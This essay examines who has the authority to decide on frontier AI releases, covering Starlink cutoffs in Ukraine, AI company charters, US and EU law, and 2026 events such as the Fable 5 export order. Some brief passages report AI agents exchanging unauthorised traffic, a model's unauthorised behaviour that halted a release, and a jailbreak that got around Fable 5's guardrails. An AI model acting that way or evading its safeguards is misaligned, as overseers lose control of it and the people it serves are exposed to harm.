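Elon Musk declined to provide Starlink satellite internet coverage in Crimea. His biographer Walter Isaacson wrote in 2023 that Musk had switched off coverage there to prevent an attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that there had been no coverage to switch off, and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to switch it on. Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed.

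Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, cites three people who knew of an order by Musk to cut coverage around Kherson. They said that he gave the order to an engineer on or around 30 September, as Ukrainian troops were advancing, and that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Ukrainian units lost their drone images and struggled to aim their artillery, and a Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to surround Russian troops failed as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but didn't specify any errors.

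The refusal in Crimea is easier to defend than what happened near Kherson, where soldiers relied on the service and got no warning. A company may decline to take part in an attack, and nobody in Crimea had come to rely on the service.

The three people thought Musk feared a Russian nuclear strike if Ukraine advanced too far, and some senior US officials shared this fear. If he was right, the decision affected far more people than the Ukrainians, and he may have been trying to protect them. But the more people a decision could kill, the weaker the case for leaving it to one man, especially when he could have called the White House. Reuters couldn't establish whether he discussed the outage with US officials, even afterwards.

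Governments responded by trying to buy control. The Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it had a contract with SpaceX for service in Ukraine, and Ukrainian forces also began using Starshield, a military version of Starlink for government customers. In principle, this gave an elected government legal authority over the service.

In practice it was still unclear who was in charge. In mid-October 2026, Starshield terminals in Ukraine began losing their signal whenever they moved faster than 160 km/h. Some units lost drones, and the restrictions lasted about a week. Military Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) reported that officials told Reuters the order had come from inside the White House, though a senior US official denied that the president had made any such request. Alpert's *Musk's meddling in Ukraine's Starlink is a warning to every country*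 (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Musk gave the order himself. Musk said only the US military or the president could restrict Starshield. According to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk on Who Ordered Ukraine Starshield Slowdown* (2026), Trump said it wasn't him and he didn't think it was Musk.

Members of Congress from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate slowdowns in Starlink service to Ukraine. The Associated Press's *Pentagon watchdog tells lawmakers it won't investigate Starlink slowdowns to Ukraine* (2026) reported his refusal on 28 October. More than three weeks later, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, was still asking SpaceX whether it had acted alone. In his letter, he threatened to stop supporting funding for some of the company's government projects, according to The Vanguard USA's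 *Himes Says Starshield Cuts Put SpaceX Contracts in Question* (2026).

Congress had a serious penalty available but didn't know whom to penalise. A contract can give a government legal authority over a service while the company keeps the power to change it in practice. If each then says the other decided, neither has to give reasons.

Earlier in 2026, SpaceX had imposed an even lower speed limit in Ukraine, and Ukrainians had welcomed it. Russian forces had begun fitting Starlink terminals to their attack drones, and Ukraine's defence ministry had asked Musk for help. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026) reports that within a week, terminals in Ukraine stopped working above 72 km/h. The limit was technically much the same as the one in October, but the government of the people who depended on the service had requested it.

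Other governments have since tried to reduce their dependence on Starlink. International Business Times' *Musk's Starlink Admission Sparks Global Race for Independent Satellite Networks* reports that the European Union plans a network of 348 satellites, with the first launches in 2029. A second network would give Ukraine an alternative, which would protect it better than a promise from SpaceX, but Ukraine would have to wait years for it during a war.

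### Where war is different

None of these decisions conscripted anyone. That makes them easier to justify than a declaration of war, since nobody had to kill or die on command, but it also meant that the people affected couldn't exert influence by refusing to serve. A government at war has to worry that its soldiers will refuse to fight, and the British released the Indian National Army's officers for fear of a mutiny. The staff of a laboratory or launch site can refuse to work, but the people who live nearby have no such influence. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project in 1944, after he learned that Germany was not close to having a bomb, but most of the project's more than 100,000 workers didn't know what they were making.

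Harm from a new technology also tends to come more slowly than harm from an invasion. This leaves time to ask people, as Cambridge did, and makes it harder to excuse a company or university that doesn't ask. But slow harm is easier to miss. If bacteria had escaped from a laboratory, people could have been falling ill for months before anyone traced the cause.

Some of the decisions were easy to reverse but had lasting effects. SpaceX could restore a signal in minutes, but that could not help the Ukrainian troops whose attack had already failed. Pauses can also last much longer than announced. Harvard and the Swedish Space Corporation postponed the balloon flight until 2022, and it never took place. The halt in Cambridge had an end date, so the council had to vote again to extend it, and the scientists knew when they could next try to change the council's mind.

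## Who holds the decision over frontier AI, in law and in company charters

When Starshield terminals slowed down in Ukraine, members of Congress could not find out who had given the order. Control of a frontier AI company is easier to trace, because charters, prospectuses and agreements with officials show who may appoint and dismiss its directors, though they rarely show who approves each release.

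### Who can replace the directors

Anthropic explains in an account of its own governance that, by default, stockholders elect a company's directors and can remove them. The directors choose the chief executive, who hires everyone else. The chief executive can therefore release a model unless the board overrules the decision, and stockholders with most of the votes can replace directors who do so.

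| Company | Who has the votes | Who can remove the directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director, though it held only about 26% of the equity in October 2025 | The Foundation, whose own directors choose their successors |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1% on general matters; holders of ordinary shares split 49.9% | A trust, for a majority of the board; in practice the co-founders, for the rest |
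| Alphabet (Google) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, just over half in 2025 | Page and Brin, if they vote together |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61% in 2025 | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk, nearly 79% before the 2026 listing | Musk |

The percentages for Alphabet and Meta come from their annual statements to stockholders. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, reported Musk's share to the US communications regulator while SpaceX was still private. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, SpaceX's stock market listing also concentrated power with Musk.

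Zuckerberg and Musk each run a company and control its board, so either could remove a director who blocked a release. But Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is accountable to Page and Brin, who could have the board dismiss him. Shareholder votes don't make any of these men accountable to the people affected by their decisions.

Founders usually keep control by giving themselves shares with extra votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Defenders of this structure can add that a founder who can't be outvoted is free to hold back a dangerous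 product that investors want to sell, though the same control lets the founder release one against investors' wishes.

### Anthropic's trust and its seven founders

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO & Cap Table* (Negi, 2026). The prospectus Anthropic filed in October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), divides control between two bodies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Founder LLC, which belongs to the seven co-founders, holds another single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the remaining board seats.

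Each founder has one vote on how to use the second share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four of them can decide. If they can't reach a majority, Lichtenberg reports, the share's votes follow those of the ordinary shares. The founders lose this power once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. Together they seem to own about a tenth of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake. After doing so, they could still hold most of the votes with about 2 per cent of the shares.

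The Trust would find it hard to stop a particular release. It has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. It also can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous, they would have to persuade their directors to block it, or replace them with people who would. The company might release the model before they found replacements.

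A vacancy can also leave the decision to one person. Before the listing, the board had seven seats and the Trust filled four of them, but one was empty in October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) shows that the charter at that date let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. If the six sitting directors had split evenly over a release, he would have made the decision.

Still, the Trust is a more serious check than anything at Meta. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and in October they included Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. But according to Anthropic, the Trust itself appointed him. At the Federal Reserve he answered to Congress, while the trustees answer to each other under an agreement that, according to loops, is not public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees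 can overrule the Trust if they act together. The employees' votes on this depend mostly on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so they have less financial motive to overrule it.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects. This duty protects directors who turn down a profitable release. It gives the people affected, such as a patient whose hospital loses power in a cyberattack, very little, because Delaware law lets only stockholders sue to enforce it. In a listed company, those stockholders need 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth.

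### A committee that can halt a release

Of the five companies, only OpenAI has a safety committee with explicit power to stop a release. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its Foundation kept control of the new operating company. Fortune (2026) reports that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions. The committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

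The attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge OpenAI's reorganisation because the company began as a charity, and state attorneys general enforce charities' purposes on the public's behalf. They let it go ahead in return for commitments from OpenAI. The Safety and Security Committee must remain part of the Foundation, and its chair cannot sit on the operating company's board. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' profits. OpenAI must also give Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

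If OpenAI broke these undertakings, the attorneys general could go to court. They don't review individual models, so they could punish OpenAI for ignoring its committee but not for releasing a dangerous model that the committee had approved.

Fried, a critic of guardian boards whom Fortune interviewed, thinks these directors are no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023. He also says Altman chose the current board, which seems too strong, since Adam D'Angelo had voted to dismiss Altman and stayed on. But nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the board that the Foundation is supposed to oversee, and a committee made up mostly of the company's own directors is poorly placed to overrule them.

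### Directors who could not make a dismissal hold

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. In public they said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned, and one of the four directors, Ilya Sutskever, signed their letter. By the following Tuesday night, OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back under a new board.

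Hardly anyone disputes that the directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for the new board, found that they had acted within their discretion but that his conduct had not required his removal. However, they lacked de facto power, because their authority would have meant little in a company with no staff.

The philosophers Landemore and Tasioulas argue in *We need to democratize AI* that the directors were so easy to overrule partly because they lacked legitimacy. Without taking a position on whether dismissing Altman was right, they object that four people made a decision that mattered to everyone else and then explained it only in vague terms. They call the missing safeguard "deliberative accountability", the requirement that decision-makers give reasons. They propose making AI companies answerable to citizens' assemblies.

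This explanation is plausible, since people who don't know why their employer dismissed a popular leader have little reason to accept the decision. But the employees were also about to sell shares at a high price, and Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they might have revolted however good the directors' reasons were. The revolt is evidence of perceived legitimacy within the company, but it can't show whether the directors had a moral right to decide.

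The 700 employees were no better qualified than the directors to speak for the public. They were also a small unelected group, and they had more money at stake. Fried's paper uses cases like this one to argue that guardians hurt both the investors and the mission they were appointed to protect. One case can't establish that guardians generally fail, but this one does show that a veto would not be enough for OpenAI's present committee unless the staff obeyed it.

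### Duties to report and powers to stop

A company that wants to sell an AI program for reading X-rays in the United States needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, the agency had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025. It can also order a recall or withdraw its authorisation. No American authority has similar powers over the release of general-purpose models, even though people might use them to read the same X-rays.

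| Instrument | Start date | What companies must do | Can an authority stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Document their models; assess and reduce the gravest risks | Yes, within the EU |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | No; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
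| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | No; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Nothing enforceable; the signatories promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |

The European Commission has the strongest powers in the table. It can demand information from a company and evaluate its model. If it has a serious and substantiated concern about a risk to the whole Union, it can require the company to reduce that risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first discuss the problem with the company and accept binding commitments instead. A company that refuses to comply faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, which had revenue of $4.6 billion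 in 2025, the maximum would be about $138 million. The company can challenge the Commission's decision before the EU's courts in Luxembourg.

Even so, the Act doesn't require companies to get the Commission's permission before releasing a model. The Commission may learn of a danger only after customers have begun using the model, which is especially serious if the company has published the model's weights.

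California's law works mainly by requiring companies to disclose information. Under this law, the state can't stop a company from selling a model if the company reports the model's danger accurately and follows its own published framework. The fines are also small for a large company. Zvi puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, which means it took in $1 million about every eight minutes.

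Reports can still help stop a deployment. Legislators who read about several near-misses may pass a stricter law, and customers may go elsewhere. An attorney general might use a company's disclosures to seek an injunction under older nuisance or consumer protection laws. These responses take time, so a duty to report helps most when the harm comes slowly.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have forbidden companies to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, and would have let the attorney general seek a court order to stop such releases. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's lawmakers also passed a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but removed it before the law took effect. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law.

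The US Commerce Department can restrict exports. In January 2025 it issued a rule requiring a licence to send the weights of the most capable closed models abroad, but the next administration abandoned the rule in May. US law exempts export controls from most ordinary court review, so a company would have had few ways to challenge a refused licence. Export controls do not limit how people use a model within the United States.

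On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor appointed under the accord may tell a company that a model is unsafe, but the company decides what to do next.

None of the instruments in the table lets an authority order a company to release a withheld model. A hospital that wants access can complain or find another supplier, but it has nowhere to appeal.

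### What it takes to say no

In *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026), Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people give away control of AI through successive delegations until nobody is in a position to refuse. They define control as an effective capacity, held by identifiable people and institutions, to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while doing so can still change the outcome. Those who hold this capacity must also be accountable for failing to use it when they should. Warning, auditing and recommending a halt don't count as control under this definition.

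They put three questions to every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI, and want it to publish the answers:

1. Which of its own people has the power to refuse, and who is answerable if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what can they do if they think it is wrong?
3. What will it do if AI systems start producing new ones too quickly for people to check?

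An adequate answer must name a person, give the date the arrangement began or will begin, and include a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must also describe a stopping mechanism that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has ever used or tested it, the organisation should say so.

OpenAI's committee is a promising start but only partly meets this standard. Its power is dated and its members are named, but Rosenbacke and colleagues want one identifiable person to own each decision. Anthropic can name its trustees, but they can't stop a release themselves. The European Commission can stop one within its territory, though that power is untested until the Commission uses it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Credit Suisse, which collapsed in 2023. The Swiss supervisor had broad powers and had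 worried about the bank for years, but never used its strongest power before the collapse.

Their third question is probably the hardest for a company to answer. They point out that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic between AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. They propose that companies publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, and say in advance which checks they must finish before taking the next step.

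Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that governance theory explains why they chose these measures but doesn't establish that the measures will work. They also acknowledge that a company could withdraw from a contract that let an outsider stop it, or move the work to another country, so lasting oversight would need legislation. The supervisor, they add, would depend on the company for access and expertise. They disclose that three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, which gives them an interest in its adoption.

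An organisation could meet all of the paper's requirements and still lack legitimacy. Suppose a company names a safety director who has stopped two releases and would lose her job if she missed a third danger. The public would be safer, but it would have no more say in choosing her than in choosing the chief executive. The paper is mainly about whether anyone can stop a release, but a company also has to explain why that person should decide for everyone else.

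### Whose authority the deciders have

AI companies can usually show the first of the four links of derived authority, a law that empowers them. Delaware's elected legislature, for example, lets founders divide votes among share classes almost as they like. But the legislature did not choose Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's directors, and it represents only about a million people.

A company that complies with California's law has a much better claim to legitimacy, at least for Californians, than a company whose legislature never considered AI. California's representatives debated a power to stop dangerous models and enacted a duty to report instead, so the company can say that an elected government considered the matter and left the decision to it. This claim is weakest for a release that could kill large numbers of people, because it is doubtful that a legislature may leave such a choice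 to a company.

The chain of authority from citizens to decision-makers is most complete in the EU. EU citizens elect the European Parliament, which passed the AI Act together with ministers from their national governments, and the Act authorizes the Commission to make decisions on citizens' behalf. If the Commission evaluates a model and lets it stay on the market, the roughly 450 million people in the EU have had some say, through their representatives, in who made that decision. But the Commission doesn't choose which models a company builds or withholds from Europe.

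The EU and the United States together have less than a tenth of the world's population. Some other governments also have strong powers. China, for instance, requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, although its citizens can't vote those authorities out. Most countries can block a foreign company's service within their borders. Kenya could block an American chatbot, but it could not recall a model that criminals in another country were using to attack Kenyan hospitals.

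## Frontier AI decisions of 2026 and who had the right to make them

In 2026 the US government twice used existing laws against Anthropic, first procurement laws meant for hostile suppliers and then export controls. In most other cases that year, AI companies decided for themselves what to release and to whom. Nearly everything outsiders know about these decisions comes from the people who made them, who had good reason to present themselves well.

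### Two uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic let the US military use Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk if it refused. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* that this label would bar Anthropic from government contracts and force the Pentagon's other contractors to cut ties with it.

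Anthropic kept its conditions, and on 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote on X that the company's true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". In March he formally applied the label. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) says this was reportedly the first time an American company had publicly received it.

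Hegseth was right that nobody elected Amodei. Americans elected the president who nominated Hegseth, and their senators confirmed him. The military also acts on citizens' behalf, so it seems wrong for a supplier to decide what it may do. As Rozenshtein puts it, we wouldn't want Lockheed Martin to sell the Pentagon an F-35 and then say which missions it could fly.

But Anthropic could only refuse to help, which isn't a veto in the ordinary sense. The Pentagon could buy from someone else, and it already had xAI's model Grok on its classified networks. Rozenshtein thinks that, in principle, companies may choose their customers and the government may choose its suppliers, so "neither side gets to conscript the other". The charge would be more serious if Anthropic had cut the military off in the middle of an operation, as Musk reportedly did to Ukrainian troops near Kherson. Anthropic told the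 Pentagon its conditions openly, so the Pentagon could look for another supplier.

A promise to keep to "all lawful purposes" also protects people less than it seems to. Rozenshtein points out that existing surveillance laws are much older than AI that can monitor millions of people at once. Congress can hardly have decided to allow something it had never imagined, just as the parliament in the rainmaking example never decided to let a company move the clouds.

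The Pentagon had the right to stop buying from Anthropic, but the label also interfered with Anthropic's business with other companies. A week before Hegseth's announcement, Rozenshtein wrote that it was far from clear such a label would be legal. The relevant statutes cover hostile acts such as sabotage and subversion, and the only order the government had ever issued under one of them was against Acronis, a Swiss firm with reported Russian ties. If he is right, Hegseth had the support of an elected president but lacked the first link of derived authority, a law that gave him the power.

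Anthropic brought two suits against the designation because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. In the main suit, a federal judge in California paused the designation with a preliminary injunction. In the narrower one, an appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend it, ruling that Anthropic had "not satisfied the stringent requirements" for a stay. Neither ruling settled whether the designation was lawful, and the main suit was still going on in early July, according to News Anyway.

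Rozenshtein thinks Congress should make the rules for military AI. Siding with Anthropic is easy for people who distrust the Trump administration, so he asks them to imagine a later president who wants to drop xAI because it refuses to support civil rights enforcement. Most of them would want that president to be free to drop it. He also argues that Anthropic's conditions can't restrain the government for long, since the government can get AI from another company without those conditions. Only a law would still apply after a change of supplier or president.

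This seems right as far as Americans are concerned. Congress might permit the uses that Anthropic refuses, but Anthropic could still decline to sell, and citizens could vote against the members responsible. Foreigners whom an autonomous weapon might kill would have no vote in either case.

### Choosing who got Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit undiscovered flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It decided not to offer the model to the public and gave access to chosen organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. The announced partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed $100 million to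 the work, mainly as credit for using the model.

Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* calls Anthropic's decision to hold the model back reasonable but objects that it was Anthropic's to make. No regulator could have required it, and another company might release a model with the same capabilities to everyone. The article adds that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model. That claim looked too strong two months later, when the Commerce Department found a way to stop a release.

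A related objection is that no private body has the right to choose whom to protect. Anthropic's criterion partly answers this, because when Apple or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. A list of mostly American companies can therefore protect people in Brazil. In this respect, the list is much better than one the nine directors might have drawn up by picking firms they knew.

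But a hospital whose records run on a small local company's software gets little from a repair to another company's browser. If the local company was not on the list, it had to wait, and nobody outside Anthropic could add it. Two of the partners, Google and Amazon, were also among Anthropic's largest investors. They would probably belong on any sensible list, but a company that chooses its own investors as partners can't expect outsiders to assume it was impartial.

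Just Security proposes that regulators test powerful models and be able to pause them before a broad release. This would deal with a reckless company. But because the regulator would step in only when a developer wanted to release its model widely, the proposal would not have affected Project Glasswing, and Anthropic would still have chosen who got the model first.

Anthropic's control over Mythos Preview was also incomplete. Within weeks, there were reports that a group of unauthorised users had got into the model.

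### What the government ordered in June

In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra guardrails for public use. It kept Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, for selected users. On 10 June, Amodei published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calling for mandatory testing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. Two days later, the government blocked Anthropic's models.

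At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Foreign nationals could use either model only under an export licence. A US official confirmed the letter's existence to Bloomberg Government.

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone and said this was necessary to comply with Lutnick's order, presumably because it couldn't quickly tell which customers were Americans. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that Lutnick had not ordered a general shutdown. The order's legal basis was the government's power to control exports, which can cover giving technology to a foreigner already in the country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called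 this the first known use of export controls of its kind.

The government published very little about its reasons. Anthropic's statement, reproduced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had told the government about a jailbreak, a way around the guardrails, that supposedly gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic called the jailbreaks simple and said that other public models had similar weaknesses.

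The Commerce Department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. In his letter ending the controls, he mentioned an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented". The public can't tell from that phrase what the risks had been or what had changed.

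Lutnick had a stronger claim to decide than Anthropic did, at least for Americans, because he served an elected president and Congress had passed the export laws. But those laws gave his department control over exports, and it is doubtful that this included deciding whether Americans could use a new AI model at home. His claim is even harder to defend for foreign users. A Canadian firm that had built its systems on Fable 5 lost access within hours, on the orders of a government that Canadians don't elect.

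The best defence of the order is that it was an emergency and the suspension ended after 18 days. If criminals could really have turned Fable 5 into Mythos, waiting for a hearing would have been foolish. But an emergency power needs early review by someone other than the person who used it. The Commerce Department reviewed its own order, and Anthropic had to argue against a danger that, according to Anthropic, the department had not described in detail.

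### What the government only requested

On 24 June, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the US government wanted the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first. He said officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reports that the request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. She calls it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

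OpenAI agreed and delayed the full public launch, although nobody cited a law that required it to agree. The company said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Altman had no objection to extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

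A request from an elected government can seem obviously more legitimate than a company's own choice. Voters can remove the president, and he can dismiss his officials. Those officials may also know about threats that the company can't see, and they have no financial stake in the company. If OpenAI's directors have to guess what the public would accept, a request from the public's representatives is better evidence than the directors' own discussions.

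This argument treats the wishes of elected officials as if they were decisions of an elected government. Voters give a president an office with limited powers. When an official applies a law, people can read it, and anyone he treats unfairly can take him to court. A private request need not be written down, and a customer left off the officials' list may never learn why. Officials could also use such a list to favour their friends. A company that picks its own customers badly can at least lose business to its rivals.

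It can also be hard to tell a request from an order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the US Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles and asked for their cooperation. The commission couldn't ban a book, but a policeman usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the distributor had done. The Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship. Altman told his staff about the government's request twelve days after the Commerce Department had shut down a competitor's best models, so OpenAI would have seen the risk of refusing even without a threat.

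A request therefore adds some legitimacy if officials make it openly, explain it, and leave the company free to refuse. Such a request works like advice from people with a better claim than the company to speak for citizens. Otherwise, the company hands control to officials who don't have to defend how they use it. Nothing suggests that foreigners at risk from GPT-5.6 had a say either way.

### A framework that nobody outside may read

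The White House then formalized its requests, saying on 1 August that it had finished a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. It did not publish the framework, so the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to obtain it a month later. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the group's own account of the case, Allen (2026) claims that the framework has no legal authority "of any kind" and lets the executive branch choose which companies can sell their products.

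On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them, citing exemptions that include national security. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that one of the records was a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

Officials may well have good reason to hide how they test a model for hacking ability, since attackers could learn from it. But Protect Democracy had also asked which law allowed the framework and who the "trusted partners" were, and naming the law seems unlikely to help an attacker. Until the government answers, the companies can't properly cite the framework as democratic approval of their releases, because citizens can't know what anyone approved.

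### Released, restricted and withheld in the autumn

On 1 September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk under its own safety rules. Two days later it began to release the model. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI kept the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. By the end of the month OpenAI had halted the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, it did so because its researchers had raised safety concerns, including about unauthorised behaviour by the model.

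These decisions are decent evidence that companies will sometimes withhold a model they could sell. OpenAI gave up a launch that its customers wanted, and its researchers' objections seem to have mattered. But OpenAI wrote the rules, tested both models against them and decided what the results meant. People who would have withheld GPT-6 Astra too had no say in the decision.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November, OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. In September it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost". The familiar problem is that several companies can each act alone.

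Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first restricted who could use it. But between mid-October and 18 November it rolled out four frontier models in the Gemini 4 series, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Even a few weeks' head start is valuable to the first users if the model is better than anything their competitors have.

### Anthropic's delay of 30 November

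On 30 November Amodei published an essay about what Anthropic had held back, and some reports merged two separate decisions. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a release delay, while Scripps News distinguishes the two decisions. Johnson also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its controls.

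Amodei said the training delay was meant to improve security around the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning that it behaves as people intend. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said no particular incident had caused the delay and he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January. He called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

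Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that anyone outside Anthropic could know whether a pause had happened, because nobody else had seen the original date or will see training begin. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay to investors as a business risk in its October prospectus before presenting it to the public as an act of caution. The author accepts that something was moved, since a false statement in a prospectus could get the company into legal trouble. This is a fair reading. Securities law gives outsiders some reason to believe that Anthropic delayed its training, but not to believe that six weeks was the right length or that the work is finished.

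Anthropic needed little authority to postpone the training, because the delay puts no outsider in new danger and the company can end it whenever it likes. But if AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei expects, some patients will die because of delays like this one. He wrote in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that his own father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

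Who decides to resume matters much more. In January a few people at Anthropic will judge whether their own safety work is good enough to train a more powerful model. Outside evaluators, including the research organisation METR, now work inside the company and may tell its leaders that the safety work isn't good enough. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi doubts that the companies have given evaluators the employee-like access they promised. Even with full access, evaluators can only advise unless they have the power to stop the training.

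### A power to block models

Amodei doesn't think companies should keep this decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November), he outlined five elements of a law for frontier companies: risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successor, and limits on the overall pace of progress. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that regulators could block a model's release, its training or its use inside the company if the risk was unacceptable. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds that models couldn't pass without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei didn't suggest values for them.

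The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Anthropic has begun to observe a 14-day wait, which doesn't apply to safety research. It treats its voluntary measures as experiments and hasn't promised to keep them.

Amodei's request for a blocking power fits what Anthropic said when the government suspended Fable 5. XPR Media's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In June, officials had used a power that Congress wrote for exports. Under Amodei's proposal, Congress would debate a power meant for blocking unsafe deployments, and a company would know in advance what it had to show.

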